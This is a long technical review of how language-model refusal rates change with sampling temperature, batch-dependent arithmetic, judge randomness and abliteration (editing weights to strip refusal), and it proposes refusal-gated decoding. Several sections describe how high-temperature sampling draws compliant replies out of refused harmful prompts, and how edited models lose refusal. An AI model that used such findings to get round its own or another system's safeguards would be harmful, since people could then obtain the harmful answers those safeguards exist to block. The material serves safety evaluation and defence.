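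The category figures imply about 100 unstable copyright requests, 26 on hacking and 6 on misinformation, or 132 together. But the overall figure for Llama 3.1 8B under the Llama judge is 14.3% of 876, or 125, so the two must come from different sets of labels. The concentration in copyright requests still affects how far the flip rates generalise, because a benchmark without them would probably show fewer flips. The paper also gives conflicting sources for its requests, naming BeaverTails in one place and AdvBench and HarmBench in another.

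Wording had a weaker effect. Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable, and requests of several sentences were slightly less stable. Both correlations were about 0.2 in size, and Larsen presents them as exploratory.

### More flips without more compliance

A higher flip rate does not necessarily mean weaker refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, flips were most common at T = 1.0, but compliance was lowest there, at 3.0% compared with 5.9% over all four temperatures. The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. Qwen 3 had both the highest refusal rate (92.5% of answers) and the highest flip rate over all settings, while Gemma had the lowest of both, refusing in 78.6% of answers.

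The two measures also moved separately in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which reports flips on up to 53.0% of decisions at T = 1.0 in conditions where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

Larsen suggests that compliance fell at T = 1.0 because some replies were too incoherent to help with the harmful request. This is plausible, since the study used no truncation and La Rosa found many more unusable answers in some open models at T = 1.3 than at T = 0.7. But T = 1.0 is a common default, and chat models usually write readable text at that setting. Incoherence would explain the drop from about 6% to 3% only if it spoiled roughly half of the replies that would otherwise have complied.

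Copyright requests may make that less far-fetched. A few unlikely tokens can spoil a reply meant to reproduce a passage word for word, even if it is still fluent English, and a judge might then no longer count it as compliance.

Compliance could also have fallen without any loss of quality. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced at least one compliant answer in 20 tries, and the model complied about half the time in the median case among these. Most of the compliance therefore came from a small group of requests with a high chance of compliance, and that chance could fall. A higher temperature could have shifted some probability from complying to declining, as in the earlier example with four possible openings.

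If the replies at T = 1.0 are mostly sound, the rise in the flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6% reflects real changes in whether the model answers, but if incoherent replies are common, it is partly a result of damaged text.

### Agreement with a majority of the same answers

Larsen also tested how reliable a single answer is. For Llama 3.1 8B under the Llama judge, Larsen took the most common label among the five answers at each temperature and treated it as the ground truth. The label of one answer drawn at random from those five matched it for 98.7% of requests under greedy decoding, 95.1% at T = 0.3, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1.0. With all 20 answers pooled, the figure was 92.5%, which Larsen describes as an error rate of about 8% for evaluations that use one answer per request.

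"Ground truth" is a misleading name for this label, because the answer being tested is one of the five that determine the majority. Its chance of matching is the share of the five that have the majority label, which is the stability index. The 90.3% is therefore the mean stability index at T = 1.0, and is not based on any outside information about which label is right.

Agreement is also inflated because the answers being tested come from the same set that determines the majority. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time and otherwise complies. On average, an answer picked from a set of five matches that set's majority 70% of the time. A sixth, newly sampled answer would match only 54% of the time, partly because the majority of the five is compliance about 32% of the time. Drawing three of the five answers instead of one raises agreement to 94.8% at T = 1.0, but drawing all five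 gives 100% by construction. The comparison therefore can't establish that three or five answers are enough.

A request's refusal probability describes it better than a single label of refusal or compliance, even if the label is the majority over unlimited answers. If the model refuses a request 60% of the time, the majority label is refusal, yet two in five users would get the harmful answer. An evaluator who samples one answer and gets compliance has not made an error, because compliance is a real and fairly common outcome.

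Sampling only one answer per request distorts a benchmark's average refusal rate less than an 8% error rate suggests. The estimate of the average is unbiased, since mistakes in both directions tend to cancel. Suppose that each of the roughly 207 requests on which Llama 3.1 8B flipped at T = 1.0 was a coin toss between refusal and compliance, and that the rest were fixed. The refusal rate over all 876 requests would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That could happen when two models are within a point or two of each other, or when a claim concerns particular requests, but a change in refusal from 95% to 5% is far larger than this variation.

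The 98.7% for greedy decoding measures agreement between greedy answers, so a rerun usually gives the same label. It doesn't measure how well the greedy label predicts what the model does at T = 1.0, which is what matters if people use the model at that temperature.

### Why greedy runs differ

At temperature zero, the five seeds amount to five repeats of the same greedy run, which in principle should produce the same text. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies for 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

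The main cause of the disagreement left at temperature zero is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100, and a second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds many products to compute each token's score, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests it is processing together.

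The difference in the final score is usually tiny and has no effect if one token leads clearly. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, one run can produce the first and the next run the second. The model then continues from different text, and the replies can drift further apart with every token. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out that hosted models can have another source of variation. Many of them use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, and this routing can also vary between runs.

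In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven defences for Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. When they reran 700 prompts with greedy decoding and identical text, 6.3% of the replies changed. In the median case, the old and new replies matched for 448 characters before splitting into different but coherent continuations. They attribute the splits to near-tied tokens and to how the software had grouped the prompts into batches.

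A model's wording changes much more often than whether it refuses. The first few tokens usually determine whether a response is a refusal or an answer, and 448 characters is well past that point. In Larsen's test at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5's wording varied on more than 80% of the requests, but the labels its responses received varied on only 9.2%. A numerical difference is most likely to turn a refusal into an answer when the near-tie is in the opening words, which means that the model was already almost as likely to answer as to refuse.

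### Testing the effect of batches

Servers that run language models save time by processing several requests together in a batch. An evaluator may send requests one at a time, while the same model in public use processes each request alongside other people's. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching affects refusal by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions served as a control.

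In an initial test of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, scoring errors produced most of the apparent flips between refusing and answering. The automatic scorer found a changed label on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the control questions, which suggested that refusal was especially fragile. One person then read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 to be genuine changes in behaviour. Most of the others were errors such as a reworded refusal that the scorer no longer recognised. The correction lowered the estimated rate for safety prompts to about 0.16%, but this figure is rough because a single person reviewed so few cases.

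The difference in flip rate between safety prompts and control questions also nearly disappeared in a larger test with 15 models. Flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and models whose wording changed more between batch conditions also flipped more often (a correlation of 0.91). Of the flips, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 flips went toward compliance. That test detected no effect on the overall rate, but it could have missed a change smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

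To check the cause, Kadadekar took 55 cases that had flipped before and reran them in two ways on the same hardware. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, 22 of the 55 flipped again. With a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch, none flipped, and the text of every reply stayed the same. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those flips. The test gives little information about how common such flips are, because it included only cases that had already flipped, and it covered three small models on one type of processor.

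The corrected rate of 0.16% is far below the 5% to 12% of requests that flipped at temperature zero in Larsen's study, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen counted a request as flipped if any of five runs received a different label, even if the change was only between refusal and a partial answer. No human reader removed the scoring errors from Larsen's figure. The models, software versions and requests also differed. Larsen's figure is therefore best read as disagreement in the whole measurement, including the judge, and the 0.16% as an estimate of how often a batch change alters a small model's behavior.

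At a flip rate of 0.16%, an evaluator who reran a 100-prompt test under another batch condition would see a genuine flip in about one of six reruns. One flip hardly affects a claim that refusal fell from nearly all prompts to nearly none, but it can determine whether a test shows that refusal fell to exactly zero or that a particular prompt now gets an answer.

### Randomness in the judge

Larsen checked whether the Claude judge labels identical replies consistently, using the requests for which all five greedy replies were the same. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, and probably more, because the check excludes every request where the wording varied. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51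 of the 81 flips, though requests with identical replies may not be typical.

Part of the reason is that the study set no temperature for the Claude judge, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same omission in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. For answers near the line between pass and fail, the verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. A single run would have given a definite verdict with no sign that the next run might reverse it.

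Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent but doesn't stop them from changing between identical calls. Tamba still saw the verdict change on one or two of seven borderline answers, even when the settings allowed the judge only its most probable token at each step. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls to a judge at temperature zero. The scores differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and the verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7%. Judges are also language models running on shared servers, so batching and rounding can affect their verdicts in the same way as the replies they judge.

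As with refusal, individual verdicts can vary widely while averages barely change. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports judging each of 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the scores for one reply rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at T = 1.0, but the average scores ranked the replies equally well at every temperature. The physics study found that a model marking 1,151 exam answers had nearly the same average error at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.8. An average over many replies can stay accurate despite a noisy judge if the judge's errors don't favor one direction. But noise can inflate a count of requests that ever changed their label, because each random verdict can only add flips.

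Alotaibi and Ahmed dealt with the noise by judging every distinct reply five times and taking the majority verdict. They stored each verdict so that identical replies always received the same label. This makes the labels more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. On 341 replies where the five judgments had split, a human reader agreed with the majority 56% of the time, which was no better than chance given how often each label occurred. On a random sample of 80 unanimous verdicts, the reader agreed with 79%. A split vote is therefore a useful sign that a label is doubtful, and recording only the majority verdict hides that sign.

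### Models without a temperature setting

For some newer commercial models, evaluators can no longer choose greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and the server rejects requests that use certain values of these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Other providers have narrower restrictions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of zero, so the evaluators left the setting out and accepted that the model's answers would vary.

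Anyone who runs an open model such as Kimi on their own hardware can still decode greedily. With GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, an evaluator cannot measure a greedy refusal rate or match the temperature used for another model. Each answer is a single sample under settings the provider controls, and only repeated requests can show how much the answers vary. The same applies when these models serve as judges. Tamba notes that the temperature setting had already been removed from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which rules out the usual first step for making a judge's verdicts repeatable.

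## Seven recent models sampled at high temperature

Larsen's tests stopped at T = 1.0. Howard and colleagues went up to T = 2.0 with seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They sampled replies to the prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2.0, 91.9% of sampled replies were still refusals on average. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

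### Keeping text readable at T = 2.0

High temperatures used to be of little practical interest because the text became incoherent. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) notes that top-p doesn't prevent this because it lets in more improbable tokens as the distribution flattens. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) had an automatic judge compare stories by Llama 2 7B with stories the same model wrote at T = 1.0 without truncation. Top-p stories won 62% of the comparisons at T = 1.0, 4% at T = 1.5 and none at T = 2.0. At T = 2.0, min-p still won 49%, and their proposed method, p-less sampling, won 66%.

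P-less sampling has no setting to choose. After applying temperature, it keeps every token whose probability is at least

Σ_i p(i)²

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is an average of the token probabilities in which each token counts in proportion to its own probability. In the rainbow example at T = 3, "light" had 34.4%, and its square alone is 11.8%. That already exceeds the 8.1% of "sunlight", so p-less would keep only "light", whereas min-p kept both words.

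Under p-less, a moderate rise in temperature can make compliance common in a model that would otherwise always refuse. If only two tokens are possible, the threshold lies between their probabilities, so p-less always discards the less probable one, as greedy decoding does. A model that leans 60% to 40% toward refusing at T = 1 would therefore refuse every time. At T = 2, the odds of refusing fall from 1.5 to about 1.2. If thousands of other tokens together take half of the probability, the refusing token has 27.5% and the complying one 22.5%. The threshold then drops to about 12.6%, so p-less keeps both tokens and the model complies 45% of the time.

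Howard and colleagues used p-less only for Llama 3.1 8B. In a pilot with that model's default truncation, top-p at 0.9, their detector for incoherent text flagged 70.5% of replies at T = 1.5 and nearly all at T = 2.0. They ran the other six models with the settings that the developers ship or recommend, which combine top-p with a top-k limit of 20 or 64 tokens. Top-k is an older method that excludes the long tail of unlikely tokens at any temperature, so it did much to keep these models' replies coherent.

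Text sampled at T = 2.0 can be readable but still worse than text sampled at T = 1.0. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Mistral 7B with min-p solved 30.9% of a set of school mathematics problems at T = 1.0 but 6.2% at T = 2.0. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the evidence for min-p, including a second study in which people rated stories. In that study, min-p beat older methods only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in other conditions. Someone who wants varied output might therefore choose T = 2.0, but it isn't an obvious improvement on T = 1.0.

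Some newer truncation rules do not depend on temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proves that its method keeps the same set of tokens at every temperature. Under such a rule, a complying token excluded at T = 1.0 would also be excluded at T = 2.0, and raising the temperature would change only the relative probabilities of the tokens the rule keeps.

### One sample and ten samples

The test used 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. About half were harmful prompts that a model should refuse, and the rest were harmless prompts that it should answer. Each model gave one greedy reply to every prompt, then ten sampled replies at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 128 tokens. Three language models trained to judge safety labelled the replies by majority vote.

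The judges labelled between 1,107 and 1,313 of each model's greedy replies as refusals. The table shows the results for those prompts under sampling. The preserved share is the average over the three benchmarks, and incoherent replies count as not preserved. The last three columns give the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

| Model | Preserved, T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | Any non-refusal in 10, T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
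|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
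| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Every model preserved fewer refusals as the temperature rose, but much of the drop had already occurred at T = 1.0, a common default. On average, 11% of refused prompts got at least one non-refusal in ten tries at that temperature, rising to 23% at T = 2.0. Llama 3.1 had the largest relative increase, nearly fivefold, most of it above T = 1.5. P-less sampling may partly explain this, since it acts almost like greedy decoding until the distribution is flat enough for it to keep less probable openings.

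The non-refusals were concentrated on a minority of prompts. If the 8.1% of replies lost at T = 2.0 had all been coherent non-refusals spread evenly across prompts, 57% of prompts would have had at least one in ten samples (1 − 0.919^10). Even if half of the loss were incoherent text, the figure would be 34%, still well above the observed 23%. So most refused prompts were refused in all ten samples, while a smaller group repeatedly received non-refusals.

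Incoherent replies lower the share of refusals preserved but don't count as non-refusals. Qwen3.8 preserved fewer refusals than Gemma-4-E4B at T = 2.0, yet fewer of its prompts had at least one non-refusal in ten tries. It also produced the most incoherent text, up to 7.2% of replies to one group of WildJailbreak prompts.

Not every lost refusal is a safety failure, because models also refuse some harmless prompts. Of the 1,107 prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 88 were harmless. The published percentages imply that these 88 accounted for about a quarter of the refusals the model lost at T = 2.0.

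To check the judges, three of the researchers labelled 50 replies. Their majority agreed with the judges on 45. The judges labelled the other five as refusals, but the researchers decided two to one each time that they weren't. The majority confirmed all 25 replies that the judges had labelled as non-refusals. The sample is small, but it hints that the judges were more likely to mislabel non-refusals as refusals than the reverse.

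A single run at high temperature can also be misleading. For Gemma-4-E4B on WildJailbreak, the preserved share averaged 86.3% over the ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, so a single seed could easily have given 81% or 91%. If the replies to the 967 prompts had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.1 points, so replies within a run must have varied together. Reusing the same random draws for every prompt would have this effect, although Gemma-4-E2B showed no excess variation on the same benchmark.

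### Leaving the opening words

Howard and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B to see what changes at high temperature. The model's leaning toward refusing or complying can already be read at the last token of the prompt, but the words come later in the computation. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each of the model's 28 layers into a ranking of possible next tokens. When the model was about to write "sorry", that word didn't rank first until layer 22 or 23.

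Temperature affects how tokens are drawn after the prompt, not the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The researchers compared Qwen2.5's replies sampled at T = 2 with its greedy replies on 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. The first four tokens matched the greedy reply in 57% of samples. Another 19% opened with different words that still matched a known refusal phrase, and the remaining 24% matched no known refusal phrase.

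Most samples that opened differently from the greedy reply still refused. On the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, only 6.2% of replies at T = 2.0 were coherent non-refusals, up from 4.3% at T = 1.0. The share of replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share that the judges counted as refusals fell only from about 96% to 93%. The model was declining in less standard ways, for example by advising against the idea or saying that it was there to give legal advice. Matching a list of opening phrases would therefore have overstated the drop in refusals, giving 25 percentage points instead of about 3.

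The researchers also measured how often features associated with refusal were active over the first four tokens of a reply. Features are patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to respond to one kind of content. One late-layer feature was active at 48.7% of these positions at T = 1, 41.4% at T = 2 and 35.5% at T = 3. Control features that were active about as often overall as the refusal features hardly changed between T = 1 and T = 2. The late-layer feature was active 56.1% of the time in samples that repeated the greedy opening, but 26.3% of the time in samples that opened with a different refusal phrase.

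These measurements fit the account by Qi and colleagues, in which the first few tokens largely determine the rest of the reply. But they don't show that a weaker feature causes the model to comply. The late-layer feature responds to refusal-style wording, so it would be less active in any reply that used other words. Howard and colleagues didn't strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether the reply changed, and they measured it in only one of the seven models.

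### A greedy check before sampling

A greedy refusal is usually recognizable within a few tokens, so Howard and colleagues propose checking for one before sampling. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, starts a greedy reply and compares it after each token with a list of refusal openings, some of them learned separately for each model. If the text stops matching, the decoder discards it and samples a new reply from the original prompt. Otherwise, it finishes the greedy reply and returns it, so the user gets the refusal at any temperature.

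At T = 2.0, this raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten replies fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts that the model answers, the discarded check used 1.4 to 3.1 extra tokens on average and raised the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the response time. A variant that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether it is likely to refuse, and skips the check when the estimate is clear, added at most 0.5%.

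Screening prompts with a separate safety classifier protected refusals about as well as refusal-gated decoding did, but it interfered with many more answers. Of the JailbreakBench prompts that Llama 3.1 would have answered, one classifier sent 77% to greedy decoding, which removes the variety that high temperature is meant to provide. Refusal-gated decoding kept ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that a model would have answered, across every model and benchmark.

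The check misses refusals that open in an unfamiliar way. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, mostly because they began by changing the subject or objecting to the request instead of declining it. About four in five of the sampled replies to these prompts were still refusals, which kept the overall loss to 4.3%. The check missed only 2.5% of Llama 3.1's refusals, but 40% of the sampled replies to those prompts were non-refusals.

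With the check, the models answered harmless prompts between 0.2 and 8.1 percentage points less often than with direct sampling, because the decoder returned every greedy refusal it recognised, including mistaken ones. The check also has no effect when the model answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding.

### The effect of starting from refusals

The 91.9% figure covers only prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only lower it from 100%. Under the two-outcome model, prompts that a model answers with greedy decoding should produce some refusals as the temperature rises, but the preserved share excludes those prompts.

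Howard and colleagues don't separately report refusals on harmful prompts that the model had answered under greedy decoding, but for Qwen2.5 these can be calculated from their appendices. One appendix lists the outcomes for harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, and another gives the refusal rate over all 1,300 harmful prompts. Subtracting the first group's refusals from the total leaves the refusals on prompts that the model had answered. The table shows the average over ten runs at T = 2.0.

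| Greedy reply to a harmful prompt | Prompts | Refused when sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,019 | about 943 |
| Not a refusal | 281 | about 41 |
| All | 1,300 | about 984 |

Sampling removed about 76 of the greedy refusals (7.5%) but added about 41 new ones, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell only from 78.4% to 75.7%. Qwen2.5 refused in about one of seven samples when it had answered the harmful prompt under greedy decoding.

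The same offset appears to occur in the other models. Across all harmful prompts, every model refused less often at T = 2.0 than under greedy decoding. The drop ranged from 0.9 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B to 8.7 in Qwen3.8, with an average of 3.5. These smaller changes are closer to the nearly flat averages in Llama 2 than one would expect from the preserved shares. On the XSTest prompts, Gemma-4-E2B refused harmful requests more often when sampled (85.1%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%).

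Refusal-gated decoding keeps most greedy refusals and samples replies to the remaining prompts, so any refusals beyond the greedy total must come from prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding. With this method, Gemma-4-E2B refused 86.2% of the harmful XSTest prompts, 2.7 points above its greedy rate. It had answered only 33 of the 200 prompts under greedy decoding, so it must have refused in at least 16% of its sampled replies to those 33. The share would be higher if any greedy refusals were lost, because additional refusals on the same 33 prompts would have to offset them.

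*S-Eval* had made the same selection in 2024. Its test changed one setting at a time, trying temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Raising top-k lowered safety at first, but further increases made little difference, perhaps because the tokens they added were too improbable to matter. Each model ran with a single fixed seed, so the test does not measure how much scores vary between runs.

The selection in the randomness test probably removed many more prompts for some models than for others. In *S-Eval*'s main English results, which used each model's default decoding, the smallest Qwen model gave safe replies to 47.6% of prompts and the 13B Llama 2 model to 85.1%. If greedy decoding gave similar figures, the test excluded about half of the prompts for the small Qwen model.

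Both tests left out the prompts that matter most for a refusal-removed model. Such a model answers nearly every prompt greedily, so a test that starts from greedy refusals would have almost nothing to measure. Residual refusal would appear as sampled refusals on greedily answered prompts, as it did in one of seven samples from the intact Qwen2.5. That rate can't be applied directly to a refusal-removed model, because the harmful prompts that an intact model answers may be mild or ambiguous, while a refusal-removed model also answers prompts that it once refused firmly. Selecting only greedily answered prompts would bias the result in the other direction, since sampling could then reveal only a return of refusal.

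## Models edited to stop refusing and scored on one greedy answer

Testing whether sampling brings refusal back requires models that have lost it. Editing a model's weights or internal activity so that it stops refusing is usually called abliteration. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) measured the refusal left in 42 models edited this way, using one greedy reply to each prompt. Fine-tuning can also remove refusal, but Young did not include it. Young estimated how much the results depend on the prompts and the editing run, but not how they would change if the replies were sampled.

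### Residual refusal after editing

Young tested whether removing refusal leaves more of it in newer models than in older ones. The study used five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family: two from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young edited each model with four methods, or five for the smaller Qwen pair.

The test set had 972 harmful prompts. Of these, 772 came from four public benchmarks, and the other 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled from public collections. Forty-four of the 972 also appeared, exactly or nearly, in the dataset used to edit the models. Excluding them changed each difference between an older and a newer model by at most 1.9 percentage points.

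Each model gave one greedy reply of at most 512 tokens to each prompt, with the same one-line system prompt. Two of the newer Qwen models normally write a chain of thought, which can itself contain a refusal, but Young switched reasoning off. WildGuard, a language model trained to label refusals and harmful content, labelled every reply. Residual refusal is the share of the 972 replies labelled as refusals.

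| Model | Unedited | Lowest after editing | Highest after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 33.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |
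| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |

The lowest refusal rate was 0.6%, or 6 refusals in 972 prompts. The highest, 90.1%, came from a failed edit of the same model, which had refused slightly less often before the edit. Excluding that edit, the highest rate was 74.3%, so a model edited to stop refusing may still refuse about three in four harmful prompts.

The same method sometimes left very different refusal rates in different releases of a model family. One method left 3.6% refusal in OLMo-2-32B and 65.0% in its successor, while another left 26.6% in Gemma-2-27B and 0.6% in Gemma-4-31B. Because the differences went both ways, Young concluded that removal had not become uniformly harder. These rates apply to particular edits, and other edits can leave less refusal. A public edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the same prompts, compared with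 14.0% for the lowest of Young's four edited versions.

### One decoding setting for every model

Young decoded every model the same way because refusal is highly sensitive to decoding settings. This makes sense for comparing models. Developers recommend different temperatures, so if each model ran at its own default, a difference in temperature could look like a difference in residual refusal.

Greedy decoding also gave repeatable totals. Young rescored 46 edited models and their unedited originals on the 100 prompts used during editing, mostly on a different type of graphics processor. In all 46 runs, the original model's refusal count was the same as before. Labels on individual prompts could still have changed in both directions, as they did between greedy runs in Larsen's study. The edited models' counts varied slightly more, but 37 of the 46 changed by no more than two refusals. Young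 had rebuilt some of the edited models on other hardware between scorings, which probably explains the largest changes.

When two models are compared at the same decoding setting, the result holds only for that setting. In the OLMo pair, one method left the older model refusing 13.3% of prompts and the newer one refusing 10.8%. Suppose the older model either almost always or almost never refuses any given prompt, while the newer model has a 5% chance of refusing each prompt that it answers under greedy decoding. If the newer model also keeps refusing every prompt it refuses under greedy decoding, it would refuse 15.3% of prompts when sampled (10.8 + 0.05 × 89.2), which is more than the older model's unchanged 13.3%.

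Young acknowledges this limit and suggests that greedy decoding may overstate how often models refuse under sampling, perhaps by different amounts in older and newer models. Young cites a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that changing only the decoding settings raised the misalignment rate in 11 open models from 0% to more than 95%. As the Llama 2 case showed, those rates came from the best of many replies, so they support the idea that a persistent user could get past residual refusals but are weak evidence that the average refusal rate would fall.

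Whether greedy decoding overstates or understates refusal should also depend on how often the edited model still refuses. As a hypothetical example, sampling might turn 10% of a model's greedy refusals into answers and 5% of its greedy answers into refusals. A model with 74.3% greedy refusal would then refuse about 68.2% of prompts when sampled, so greedy decoding would overstate its refusal by about six points. A model with 0.6% greedy refusal would refuse about 5.5% when sampled, so greedy decoding would understate its refusal by about five points.

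With these made-up rates, the two effects cancel when the greedy refusal rate is one third. For the intact Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2.0, the corresponding rates calculated from Howard and colleagues' results were about 7% and 15%, which would put the balance point at two thirds. Most of Young's edited models refused less often than that. But editing may have changed both rates, so these figures can't predict what any of Young's models would do.

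### Prompts, editing runs and sampled replies

With 972 prompts, the sampling error from the choice of prompts is small. An edited Qwen3.8-27B refused 40.4% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 37.4% to 43.5%.

The mix of prompts matters more. Averaged over three of the methods, the newer Gemma model kept 4.7 points more refusal than the older one. It kept 49.3 points more on the malicious-code prompts but 6.8 points less on the public benchmarks. Adding prompts in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 4.7, but 4.7 would still describe neither group well.

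The result also depends on the editing run, because the software makes random choices while it searches for an edit. Young repeated all ten edits in the smaller Qwen pair with a new random seed. The new seed produced a different edited model, which replied also using greedy decoding, whereas Larsen's seeds produced new replies from the same model.

Residual refusal changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. After the first run, one method appeared to leave 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one. After the second run, the difference was zero. Young summarised the variation as a standard deviation,

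σ = √( Σ d_i² / 2n )

where d_i is the difference between the two runs for edit i, and n is 10. The sum is divided by 2n because each difference includes the variation of two runs. The result was 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1. Three of the second runs also used a smaller batch size, and without them the estimate falls to 7.2.

The difference between the scores of two separately edited models varies more than either score alone, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points (9.2 × √2, before rounding). Young treated a difference as larger than run-to-run noise if it exceeded twice that, or 25.9 points. Only 5 of the 16 differences in the four larger pairs exceeded this threshold.

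That count assumes that the variation is the same at every refusal level. If the variation is larger near 50% than near 0% and 100%, only the OLMo rise from 3.6% to 65.0% exceeds the noise. The ten repeated edits fit both assumptions about equally well. They also come from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, so applying the estimate to models with 22 to 32 billion is an extrapolation.

Two runs of the same method can also leave refusals on different prompts. Young measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.79 across the ten repeated edits.

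The 9-point variation applies to any claim that a method removes refusal, because such a claim covers future editing runs. Someone who has downloaded one edited model has fixed weights, so they need to know how often that model refuses at the temperature they use. Measuring how much editing runs differ requires repeating the edit, while measuring the effect of sampling requires many sampled replies from the same edited model.

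Young did not measure how replies from the same edited model vary under sampling. Sampling would probably add little random noise to the overall rate. With one independently sampled reply per prompt, the rate's standard deviation over the 972 prompts can't exceed 0.5/√972, or about 1.6 percentage points. Correlated draws can make it larger, as the swings between seeds in Gemma-4-E4B suggested.

A shift in the average is the bigger concern. The move from 0.6% to 5.5% in the made-up example would not shrink with more prompts, and greedy replies alone could not reveal it. Young's confidence intervals don't account for such a shift because they describe the greedy rate.

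### Counting refusals in unfinished replies

During editing, the software searched the first 100 tokens of each greedy reply for 33 words and phrases typical of refusals. In the final test, WildGuard classified the whole reply. Young later applied both methods to the final test's replies, and the averages over the 42 edited models almost matched, at 32.0% for the keyword list and 31.5% for WildGuard.

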